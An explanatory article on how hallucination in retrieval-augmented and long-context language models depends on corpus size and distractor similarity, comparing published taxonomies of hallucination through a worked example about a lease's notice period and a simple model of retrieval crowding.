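# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented and long-context language models: how corpus size and diversity affect it

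## How a language model answers from supplied documents

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large amount of text, and it can then state many facts without being given a document. For much practical work, these facts do not help because they are out of date or the question is about documents that were never public. People therefore supply documents with the question and ask the model to answer from them. The answer usually agrees with the documents, but sometimes it contains a figure or rule that appears in none of them or belongs to the wrong one. Such errors are commonly called hallucinations.

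Hallucination may get worse as the collection of documents gets larger and more varied. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that search often fails in large databases of similarly structured documents. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* instead warns that accuracy falls as the text given to the model gets longer. A system can have a large database without a long prompt, or the reverse.

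### The lease of unit 12

Suppose a property manager asks a model for the notice period in the 2024 lease of unit 12. The lease is 8,000 tokens long. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, and it can be a whole word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so the lease is about 5,000 to 6,000 words. Clause 17 allows either party to end the lease on sixty days' written notice. If the manager pastes in only that lease, the text contains the right answer and little that could be mistaken for it, except perhaps the notice a landlord must give before an inspection.

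In the company's archive, the same lease sits among thousands of others. The 2019 lease of unit 12 has a notice period of ninety days, and the 2024 lease of unit 21 has one of thirty. The archive also holds invoices, emails, insurance policies and the minutes of tenants' meetings. The whole archive is the corpus, which is everything the system may draw from. The passage with clause 17 is the gold passage, the one that holds the correct answer. Every other passage is a distractor, and a distractor that resembles the gold passage in topic, wording or form is a hard distractor.

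Real contracts contain many hard distractors. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset of contract clauses, includes several termination clauses that do the same job in nearly the same words but have notice periods of two weeks, 30 days, 45 days, 60 days and 120 days. *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset for legal search, uses a narrower definition that a program can measure, in which a question has a strong distractor if some irrelevant paragraph scores as more similar to the question than the relevant paragraphs do.

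### Searching the corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search picks passages from the corpus and the model writes its answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) still uses that design as the baseline for describing later ones.

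Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages called chunks. These typically hold between 100 and 1,000 tokens, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's commercial search service defaults to chunks of 800 tokens, each repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before, according to its guide, *Retrieval*. At those settings, the lease of unit 12 becomes 19 chunks, and clause 17 will normally appear in two of them.

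A second model, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a question's vector $q$ and a passage's vector $d$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

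The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the lengths of the vectors, so only direction counts. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI illustrates the advantage over word-matching with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no keywords with the question but scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the most keyword overlap of the three sentences in the example but scores 28%.

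The same embedding model turns the manager's question into a vector, and the system returns the k passages whose vectors are most similar to it, a method called top-k search. In OpenAI's service, k is ten by default and can be set as high as fifty.

The embedding model processes each passage of the lease separately. Clause 17 contains the words "sixty days' written notice", but "unit 12" and "2024" may appear only on the first page, in another passage with its own vector. As Reuter and colleagues point out, splitting a document this way disconnects each passage from the document it belongs to, and in a set of non-disclosure agreements the names and dates may be almost all that distinguishes one agreement from another. The manager asks about a specific document, but the search compares the question with passages that may not show which document they came from.

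Commercial systems add steps to this basic process. OpenAI's file search tool rewrites the question, splits complicated questions into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the vector search, and reorders the combined results. By default, it then passes at most 20 passages to the model. Developers can also attach attributes to each file and restrict the search to files that match. If every lease were labelled with its unit and year, the search could skip unit 21, but archives seldom come with such labels.

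However elaborate the ranking, only the top k passages reach the model. If k is ten, a gold passage ranked eleventh contributes nothing to the answer. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, state that the model cannot compensate for relevant information that the search failed to return. That is right for a private lease but too strong for public facts, which the model may have learned in training (its model memory). On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage held the answer.

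### Writing the answer

The system now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. In the template that Kim and colleagues use as an illustration, the retrieved passages come first, then the question, then an instruction to answer using only the context. The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the system selects one, and that token joins the context for the next step. Written as a formula, with $x$ for the question, $z$ for the retrieved text and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

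$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Lewis and colleagues computed this product separately for each retrieved passage and then averaged the results, giving more weight to passages that the search scored higher. Systems today generally join the passages into one text and run the calculation once. Either way, if a reply begins "The notice period is", the next token might be "sixty" with a high probability and "thirty" with a lower one. If the system selects "thirty", every later token depends on that choice, and the sentence will read as smoothly as the correct one. This basic loop doesn't compare the finished sentence with the lease, though a developer can add a check afterwards.

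What lets clause 17 affect the word "sixty" at all is attention, the operation at the centre of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the type of network behind most current language models. At each position in the text, the model gives a score to every token up to that point. The score is the product of two vectors, one computed from the current position and one from the earlier token, scaled down by the square root of their length. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into shares:

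$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The shares are all positive and sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model adds up information from the earlier tokens in those proportions and passes the result on. It does this many times in parallel in each successive layer, with different scores each time, so no single figure describes how much attention a passage gets. Within any one calculation, though, a token's share can rise only if the shares of other tokens fall.

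### Whole documents and repeated searches

A developer can also skip the search and give the model entire documents. The limit is the context window, the most text a model accepts, and it has become large. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, that 2026 model has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up 922,000, enough for about 115 leases the length of unit 12's. Anthropic advises developers that a collection under 200,000 tokens, or some 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole. Supplying whole documents removes the risk that a search drops the gold passage and keeps clause 17 in the same text as the first page of its lease, but it also places every distractor in the collection before the model. An archive of 5,000 such leases would come to 40 million tokens, more than forty times the input limit, so some selection is unavoidable at that size.

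The selection can take several steps. In agentic retrieval, as Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) call it in *Is Grep All You Need?*, the model chooses what to search for, how many searches to run and when it has enough. Under the instructions printed in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), the model starts with a short keyword search, looks through the ranking, opens a promising document, refines the search only in response to a new clue, and stops once it has enough evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, use no vector index and let the agent search the raw files with ordinary command-line tools, such as one that finds every line containing a given string.

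An agent of this kind could look for files that mention unit 12, open the one dated 2024 and search it for "notice". Unlike a single top-k step, it can recover from a bad first search. But a plain string search for "unit 12" also returns unit 120, and an agent that stops at the 2019 lease has found a notice period from the wrong year. Everything it reads also takes up space in the context. Because the output of repeated searches can outgrow the window, Li and colleagues cap each search result at 20,000 characters and replace older results with short placeholders in some of their configurations.

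### Four quantities behind "more documents"

"More documents" could mean more documents in the corpus, more documents represented in the context, more tokens in the context, or a larger share of hard distractors among the distractors in the context. The table starts from one version of the lease question and changes one of these quantities per row. The figures are invented, and each passage comes from a different document.

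| Situation | Documents in corpus | Documents in context | Tokens in context | Hard distractors among the distractors in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 17 and four other passages, 800 tokens each | 1,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 2 of 4 |
| The company adds 9,000 invoices, none of which reaches the top five | 10,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 2 of 4 |
| The system returns 25 passages of 160 tokens | 1,000 | 25 | 4,000 | 12 of 24 |
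| The system supplies the same five documents whole, at 8,000 tokens each | 1,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 2 of 4 |
| Notice clauses from two more leases replace two invoices | 1,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 4 of 4 |

In practice these quantities tend to increase together, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Pasting another fifty leases into a prompt raises the number of documents, the number of tokens and probably the share of hard distractors. In a RAG system with a fixed k, by contrast, the corpus can grow a thousandfold while the context stays the same length, and only the selection of the k passages can change. The kind of document added also matters. Sen and colleagues studied the effect of increasing irrelevant text relative to relevant text by mixing in unrelated conversations, which is different from adding another thousand leases to a collection of leases.

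### The claim as a chain of premises

The argument that larger and more varied collections produce more hallucination has several steps.

1. As a corpus grows and takes in more kinds of document, it comes to hold more rivals to the right one, meaning passages that could pass for the gold passage.
2. These rivals displace the gold passage, either in the search, by taking its place among the top k, or in the model's attention, by drawing weight away from it.
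3. The model answers anyway. It gives thirty days from the lease of unit 21, or a period that no document contains, when it should abstain, that is, state that the documents it has do not answer the question.
4. Readers and automatic checkers miss the error, because "thirty days" looks just as a correct answer would and may even come with a citation to a real lease.

If the first three premises hold, errors become more frequent as the corpus grows. The fourth premise is also needed to conclude that the errors go unnoticed. Corpus size affects only the first two premises. A model that receives the lease of unit 21 by mistake can answer or abstain whether the archive holds three documents or three million, and a reader shown "thirty days" has the same difficulty noticing the error in either case. How variety affects the first premise depends on what the new documents are. Ten thousand invoices,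 for example, make an archive more varied without adding any notice clauses.

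## What counts as a departure from the source

The word "hallucination" covers both a notice period copied from the wrong lease (unit 21's) and one that appears in no lease. Researchers have several schemes for classifying such errors. The schemes mostly agree on easy cases, such as an answer of ninety days when the context holds only the right lease and that lease doesn't say ninety days. They differ on what an answer must be consistent with, and the difference is clearer for an answer copied from the wrong lease than for most other errors.

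### Misusing the document and adding to it

Most of the schemes start from a distinction in research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the document. They call the hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. One example uses a news article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary described Khan as a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another summary was about a "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because no Nigel appears in the article. A third dated the election to 2016. That year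 is correct, but it still counts as an extrinsic hallucination because the article doesn't give it.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two words with a different test. It defines intrinsic output as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic output as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that dates it to 2021 is intrinsic. The same article reports that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started but doesn't mention China, so a summary that says China has started trials is extrinsic.

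The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ, as with the "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class it as intrinsic because the system built it from material in the article. Under Ji and colleagues' test, it would be extrinsic unless the article rules out that Khan had been mayor. The tests also differ on the lease of unit 21, where the system misused a clause that is in the source.

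Both groups accept that an extrinsic statement can be true. Maynez and colleagues call a true but unsupported statement a factual hallucination and would allow it if it improves the summary, though they note that researchers had no consensus on this. Journalists' summaries in their dataset often include true information that the article lacks, but more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Ji and colleagues add that tolerance depends on the task. It is low for summaries and text written from tables of data, and higher for open-ended conversation, where people also want the system to be engaging.

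What counts as the source also depends on the task. For a summary it is the document, and for a conversation it can be the earlier turns plus any background text. Ji and colleagues found that research on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, so an answer could contradict the source even when there was no document.

### Unfaithful and untrue

This last meaning became more common once people began asking language models questions without supplying documents. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that recent work on these models used "hallucination" only for false or unverifiable statements. True statements that the source did not support no longer counted, partly because they can be helpful.

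Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, kept both concerns and made them the two main branches of their scheme. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone, or can't be verified against them, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the model's own reasoning, and it comes in three kinds:

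- Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do what the user asked. Told to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- Context inconsistency is a conflict with the supplied text. A retrieved passage says the Nile originates in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary says it originates in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency is a conflict within the answer, as when the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

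The reply about Paris is a faithfulness hallucination even though it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the supplied text says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context.

Faithfulness and factuality are harder to distinguish with leases than with encyclopedia articles. An encyclopedia article describes facts that would be true without it, but unit 12 has a sixty-day notice period because the parties signed a lease with that term. An answer that agrees with the right lease is therefore nearly always true. It can be false if the archive holds a bad copy, or if the parties have since changed the terms in a document that never reached the archive.

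Huang and colleagues also change the older distinction when they restate it. They first describe extrinsic output as impossible to verify from the source, as Ji and colleagues do, but later as impossible to verify from the source "or external knowledge bases". The later wording would exclude the 2016 date, one of the original examples of extrinsic hallucination, because anyone can look up the year of a London mayoral election.

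*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the scheme of Huang and colleagues but describes context inconsistency as a case where the model relies on its own memory and disregards or contradicts the context. This makes the cause part of the definition. A reader can check whether a document supports a claim by comparing the two, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model relied on the document. A model might misread clause 17 and reply "ninety days", which conflicts with the lease even though memory contributed nothing. Another might ignore clause 17 and reply "sixty days" because that period was common in the leases it was trained on, and its answer would match the lease by luck.

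### Training data as the source

A model without a supplied document can still draw on its training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this to redefine the older terms in *HalluLens*. Ziwei Ji was also the first author of the 2022 survey. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the supplied context neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that contradicts the supplied context or lacks support in it. They treat factuality, meaning truth about the world, as a separate problem and don't count it as hallucination.

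They illustrate the difference between hallucination and falsehood with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the most recent games were in Tokyo. By December 2024 this is false, but it matches the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they class the answer as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. They argue that judging truth requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas judging hallucination in principle requires only knowing what the model had access to.

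Outsiders seldom know exactly what a model trained on. Bang and colleagues therefore build some of their tests from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. In another test, they ask about things that don't exist. They also don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if that part is wrong.

Their definitions overlap for the case that matters most to the property manager. Suppose the lease of unit 12 had no notice clause and the model answered "three months" anyway. The answer is intrinsic because the lease doesn't support it. It is also extrinsic, because the lease doesn't contradict it and the training data presumably has nothing on unit 12. Under the 2022 definitions, the answer is only extrinsic. *The Map of Misbelief* calls it intrinsic, because its definition of intrinsic hallucination includes inventing details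 that the context omits.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes the appeal to training data further. One of its conditions for a factual hallucination is that no item $x$ in the training data $X$ supports the statement $s$:

$$\forall x \in X : x \not\models s$$

A statement that meets this condition counts as a hallucination even if it is true. For a private lease, the correct answer of sixty days would also count as a hallucination, because the model never trained on clause 17 and can only have read that figure in the context. *HalluLens* avoids this problem by requiring that the context not support the statement.

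"Factual hallucination" has opposite meanings in different papers. Maynez and colleagues use it for a statement that is true but missing from the source document. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it for statements that are false or can't be verified, such as a claim that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah. A reader who compares rates of factual hallucination from two papers may therefore be comparing true statements with false ones.

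The same survey is just as inconsistent about "source". Alansari and Luqman define intrinsic hallucination as contradicting the source document, but their example is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, with no document involved. The answer contradicts what they call the ground truth. Their example of context inconsistency does include a passage, but the model's answer doesn't contradict it. The passage says that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and the model says that the painting dates from the 17th century. To see the error, the reader needs to know from elsewhere that Leonardo died in 1519.

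Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with reality, which joins two things that Bang and colleagues had worked to separate. Cossio also reports a formal definition from earlier theoretical work, in which a function $f$ gives the one correct output for every input $s$. A model $h$ hallucinates if, at every stage $i$ of its training, there is some input on which it differs from $f$:

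$$\forall i \in \mathbb{N}, \ \exists s \in S : h[i](s) \neq f(s)$$

This definition is useful for proving that every model hallucinates, as that work does, but less useful for sorting the manager's errors, because it describes a whole model and doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong output. A misread lease, an invented clause and a mistake in long division would all count as the same kind of failure.

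### Finer labels

Another response to the confusion has been to use more categories. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, describe eleven. Four concern the world:

- factual recall error, a single wrong fact;
- factual inference error, which includes mixing up people, periods or events;
- fabricated entity, a thing that doesn't exist;
- fictional attribution, an invented claim about a thing that does.

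Of the other seven, two are failures to do the right task or meet its requirements, and two are contradictions and structural faults within the answer, such as a recipe that lists the same quarter cup of milk twice. The remaining three are departures from a supplied text, in which the answer contradicts the text, adds baseless information or omits something. Xu and colleagues illustrate the last two with a request to correct the spelling in a sentence about a dog barking at its foe. A model that adds a squirrel on a nearby branch introduces baseless information, and one that returns only "The dog barked loudly" omits information.

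Few other schemes cover omission. Cossio's definition of intrinsic hallucination can include leaving out crucial details, but the definitions of Maynez and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues apply only to what the output contains, so they don't count omissions as hallucinations.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed the four labels in *RAGTruth* for answers written from retrieved text. The labels distinguish conflicts with the passages from baseless information, and divide each into evident and subtle cases. An evident conflict might be a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict changes the meaning by swapping in a term with different implications. Evident baseless information is an invented detail, and subtle baseless information is an inferred detail, an opinion or a common assumption that goes beyond the text.

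For the question-answering part of the dataset, Niu and colleagues gave each model three retrieved passages and told it to answer from those alone. They judge answers strictly against the supplied text, so they label a statement as a hallucination even when it may well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the text contains nothing about payment. They tag such statements so that anyone who wants a more lenient standard can exclude them. Another tag covers empty fields in structured data. If a record has no value for outdoor seating and the model writes that the restaurant has no outdoor seating, they count this as baseless, because a missing value does not mean "no". A model could make the same mistake with a property database that has an empty field for early termination.

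Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) instead use a yes-or-no main label in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a dataset of Arabic questions and answers. The label covers any claim that is incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the context. They apply it to the entire response, so a correct answer with a wrong citation, such as "sixty days, under clause 14", still counts as hallucinated. A yes-or-no label is easy to count but doesn't record which standard the response failed to meet. Bekhouche and colleagues partly make up for this by marking the erroneous words and explaining each error.

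### The lease answers against three reference points

Many of these disagreements come down to the reference point, meaning the thing that a judge compares the answer with. Training data is of little use for a private archive, which leaves three candidates: the passages the system supplied to the model, the whole corpus, and the world. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, leave the choice open in their general definition. A checker $v$ estimates how well an output $y$ agrees with the input, with external knowledge or with both, and the output is hallucinatory if the estimate falls below a threshold $\epsilon$:

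$$p_v(y \mid x_{\text{input}}, x_{\text{external}}, f) < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model that produced the output. When the input and the external knowledge disagree, the verdict depends on which one the checker uses.

The table below shows how much this matters, using variants of the lease question. In the first row, the system supplies only the 2024 lease of unit 12, and the model misstates it. In other rows, the model adds a true fact about the landlord that no document contains, or works out an end date from the notice period. In the row with the false document, the search returned only a summary sheet for unit 12, on which a clerk had typed forty-five days by mistake. In the row with the invented period, the lease of unit 12 has no notice clause. In the row with the omission, clause 17 also bars either party from giving notice in the first year. The answer of thirty days appears twice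 because the result depends on what else the search returned.

| Answer | Passages supplied | Whole corpus | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ninety days", with only the right lease supplied | Contradicted | Contradicted by the 2024 lease | False |
| "Sixty days, and the landlord was founded in 1987" | Founding date unsupported | Founding date unsupported | True |
| "Notice given on 1 March ends the lease on 30 April" | Supported by counting days | Supported by counting days | True |
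| "Forty-five days", from the mistaken summary sheet | Supported | Sheet and lease disagree | False |
| "Thirty days", from unit 21, with clause 17 also supplied | Contradicted | Contradicted by the 2024 lease | False |
| "Thirty days", from a clause of unit 21 that names no unit | Appears supported | Contradicted by the 2024 lease | False |
| "Three months", where the lease has no notice clause | Unsupported | Unsupported for unit 12 | False |
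| "Sixty days", leaving out the first-year bar | Supported but incomplete | Supported but incomplete | True but misleading |

The date of 30 April appears in no document, but it follows from clause 17. Maynez and colleagues exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) has a real example, a summary that correctly refers to three fugitives although the article never states the number. The *RAGTruth* label for subtle baseless information could cover some inferences, since its definition mentions inferred details. But the definition also says that the added information can't be verified, so the label should cover a remark that the landlord evidently wanted flexibility but not a date calculated from clause 17.

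The answer from the mistaken summary sheet is faithful, because the model reported exactly what it received, but it is wrong. A model that answered "Mars" from the document about the Olympics on Mars would likewise have passed by the definitions in *HalluLens*. An archive can't find this kind of error from the context alone. Somebody has to notice that the sheet and the lease disagree, which means looking at documents that the search didn't return.

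Every word of the answer with the omission is faithful to the source, but it would still lead a tenant in the sixth month to think that notice was possible. *HAD* has a category for such omissions, but it applies only if the task calls for a complete account of the input. It is debatable whether a short question about a notice period does, though a manager about to send the notice would say that it does.

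The invented three months can count as a hallucination under all the schemes, though its class differs between them. It is a fabrication in the plain sense, a specific answer to a question that the supplied documents don't answer. Measuring how often models do this requires experiments in which the answer is missing from the documents.

### The answer from the wrong lease

The schemes work badly for the remaining error, the thirty days of unit 21. This is a wrong-source answer, meaning that some document supports it, but not the one the question is about.

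If the search also returned clause 17, labelled as belonging to unit 12, the answer contradicts the supplied text. It then counts as intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, as a context inconsistency under Huang and colleagues', and as an evident conflict in *RAGTruth*. If the search missed clause 17 and returned only a clearly labelled clause from unit 21, nothing in the supplied text contradicts the answer, and it counts as extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. The model wrote the same words and took them from the same clause in both cases, but the label changed because the search returned different text.

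In an example from *RAGTruth*, a model copied a real range from a passage but attached it to the wrong thing. The passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. The annotators could label this an evident conflict because the correct range was in the same passage. When a corpus is cut into chunks, the correct range may be in a chunk that the model never receives.

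The categories in *HAD* have the same gap. Xu and colleagues wrote tests to decide which examples belong in each category. Baseless information must be absent from the input, but "thirty days" appears in the clause from unit 21. A contradiction must be refutable from the input, but without clause 17 the input contains nothing that refutes the answer. An annotator could still call the answer baseless by judging the whole claim (that unit 12 has a notice period of thirty days) instead of the figure alone. The category for mixing up individuals or events seems closer, but it belongs to the branch about real-world facts, and its tests assume that the output is consistent with the input.

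Two schemes come closer to covering this kind of error. Maynez and colleagues count misrepresenting material in the document as an intrinsic hallucination, even if the output doesn't contradict the document. Reporting a clause from unit 21 as a term of unit 12 fits that description if the supplied passages count as one document. Yang and colleagues mention a model that is asked to summarize the article at a given location and summarizes another chunk of text instead. They class this as a faithfulness hallucination, although none of their three subtypes is about taking material from the wrong place.

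This matters more as an archive of leases grows, because the model has more opportunities to answer from the wrong one. A check that only tests whether the figure appears in some document will accept thirty days, and a larger archive is more likely to contain any plausible period. With termination clauses as varied as those in the *ACORD* dataset, even an invented period will often match a real lease by chance. When it does, nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model copied the wrong clause or made the figure up.

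One can reasonably argue that wrong-source answers are still hallucinations. No document adequately supports the claim that unit 12 has a notice period of thirty days, which is enough to make it a hallucination under the broad definition of Maynez and colleagues. Although the figure came from a real lease, the manager who relies on the claim is no better off than if the model had invented it.

The opposing argument draws on the origin of the word. Ji and colleagues quote a psychological definition of hallucination as a perception "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus". An invented period fits this definition well, since nothing in the documents prompted it. A wrong-source answer does have a stimulus, a real clause in a real lease, so it seems more like mistaking one lease for another.

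The practical reasons for counting the two errors separately are stronger. Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factuality partly because the two need different remedies, and the same is true here. A developer can address invented periods by training the model to abstain, or by checking whether each figure occurs in a supplied passage. That check doesn't catch the thirty days of unit 21. Labeling every chunk with its unit and year, or restricting the search to the right file, helps with that error. Counting the two errors together also makes it harder to find out what a larger corpus does. If a study reports only that total hallucinations rose after an archive grew, readers can't tell whether the model is inventing more or the search is returning more of the wrong leases.

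The two categories overlap. When the search returns only the clause from unit 21, the supplied documents don't contain the answer, so a specific answer is both a fabrication and a wrong-source answer. If the clause is labeled "unit 21", the model has enough information to abstain. If the clause names no unit, the model can't tell that it came from the wrong lease, and the error is mostly due to how the system prepared and searched the archive.

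## What a larger corpus does to retrieval and to the answer

When a search returns ten passages, clause 17 doesn't reach the model if ten distractors score higher. A larger corpus contains more passages that could take those ten places. The harm depends on how often a new passage outscores the right one, and on whether the new documents also contain the answer.

### Crowding

Suppose each of $N$ distractors has a 0.0001 chance of ranking above the gold passage, independently of the others. On average, $N/10{,}000$ of them will do so. Call this average $\lambda$. The actual number varies from question to question, and it closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The gold passage gets one of $k$ places if at most $k-1$ distractors rank above it:

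$$P(\text{gold passage in top } k) \approx \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}, \qquad \lambda = 0.0001\,N$$

| Distractors | Average number above the gold passage | Chance of a place in the top 10 | Chance of a place in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 46% | Over 99.99% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 0.5% | Over 99.99% |
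| 500,000 | 50 | Almost zero | 48% |

The drop is abrupt. If the retriever returns ten passages, a developer who tests the system on 10,000 passages will see almost no failures, but it will fail on nearly every question at 200,000. Returning fifty passages delays the drop until there are about half a million distractors, but the model then has to read five times as much text.

Real systems decline more gradually because questions differ in how likely each distractor is to outrank the right passage. That chance might be one in ten million for a question containing a rare name, and one in a hundred for a question about a clause found in every lease. Suppose the questions are spread evenly between those extremes on a logarithmic scale. If the system retrieves ten passages from a corpus with $N$ distractors, a question succeeds roughly when its chance per distractor is below $10/N$. That covers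 80% of the questions at 10,000 distractors, 60% at 100,000 and 40% at a million, so each tenfold increase in the corpus lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points.

### Which additions compete

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that every new passage is equally likely to outrank the gold one. A plumber's invoice will hardly ever beat clause 17 on a question about notice periods. It is more realistic to count each kind of passage separately, with $N_g$ passages of kind $g$ and a chance $p_g$ for each:

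$$\lambda = \sum_g N_g \, p_g$$

Suppose the archive has 300 other notice clauses, each with a one-in-fifty chance of outranking clause 17, and a million invoice passages, each with a one-in-ten-million chance. On average, 6 notice clauses and 0.1 invoice passages outrank clause 17, so it reaches the top ten about 91% of the time. Adding another million invoice passages would lower that by less than one percentage point, while adding another 300 notice clauses instead would lower it to about 23%.

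Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (*FORMBENCH*, 2026) tested the effect of the kind of distractor while keeping corpus size almost constant. They used US patents for formulations such as coatings, cosmetics and foods, and had a language model write questions that are each answered by one particular passage, the gold passage. They built two corpora of nearly a million passages each. In one, the distractors are random passages from other formulation patents. In the other, they come from the same area of chemistry as the gold passages and include the rest of each gold passage's own patent.

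Their main measure, NDCG@10, is common in research on search. It gives credit for relevant passages among the first ten results, with more credit for higher positions. A passage with relevance $r$ at position $i$ earns the credit

$$c(r,i) = \frac{2^{r}-1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

NDCG@10 is the total credit of the first ten results divided by the total that a perfect ranking would earn. When there is only one relevant passage, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. An average of 0.5 could mean that the relevant passage always comes third, or that it comes first for half the questions and is outside the top ten for the rest. A model that reads all ten passages could answer every question in the first case but only half in the second.

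Every system scored lower when the distractors were similar to the gold passages than when they were random. OpenAI's larger embedding model fell from 0.213 to 0.009. It placed the gold passage in the first hundred results for 57% of the questions with random distractors and 4% with similar ones. BM25 fell from 0.467 to 0.375. It is a standard form of keyword search that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words. The best system, an open embedding model called Qwen3 that Venugopal and colleagues had trained further on their own questions, fell from 0.484 to 0.409.

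They attribute OpenAI's result to the narrow range of its similarity scores. In the corpus of similar passages, the first and hundredth results from OpenAI's model differed by only 0.096 in cosine similarity on average, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for the models they had trained. By the crowding calculation, such a narrow range would give each distractor a high chance of ranking above the gold passage. The distractors can't be the whole explanation, though, because three open models without the extra training lost only 11% to 15% of their scores with the same distractors, whereas all four commercial models fell to almost zero.

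BM25 also did well partly because the questions were written from passages, and such questions tend to share the passage's words. When Venugopal and colleagues had another model reword 1,500 of the questions, BM25's score fell by 77%, while the scores of six of the embedding models fell by between 43% and 52%.

### What happened when researchers enlarged the corpus

Venugopal and colleagues also varied the corpus size. They drew subsets of the random distractors, from about 23,000 passages to about 749,000, and repeated each draw three times. All ten embedding models got worse as the corpus grew. Voyage-3.5, a commercial model, lost 82% of its score. The Qwen3 model with extra training fell from 0.746 to 0.512, and the same model without it fell from 0.518 to 0.285. OpenAI's larger model scored almost the same as Qwen3 without extra training on the smallest corpus, at 0.497, but fell to 0.235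 on the largest. A test on the smallest corpus alone would thus have shown little difference between these two models, though they differed clearly on the largest.

These random distractors were still passages from formulation patents. For a question about a coating, they included text about food emulsifiers and rubber compounds. This is more like adding commercial leases to an archive of residential leases than adding invoices to it.

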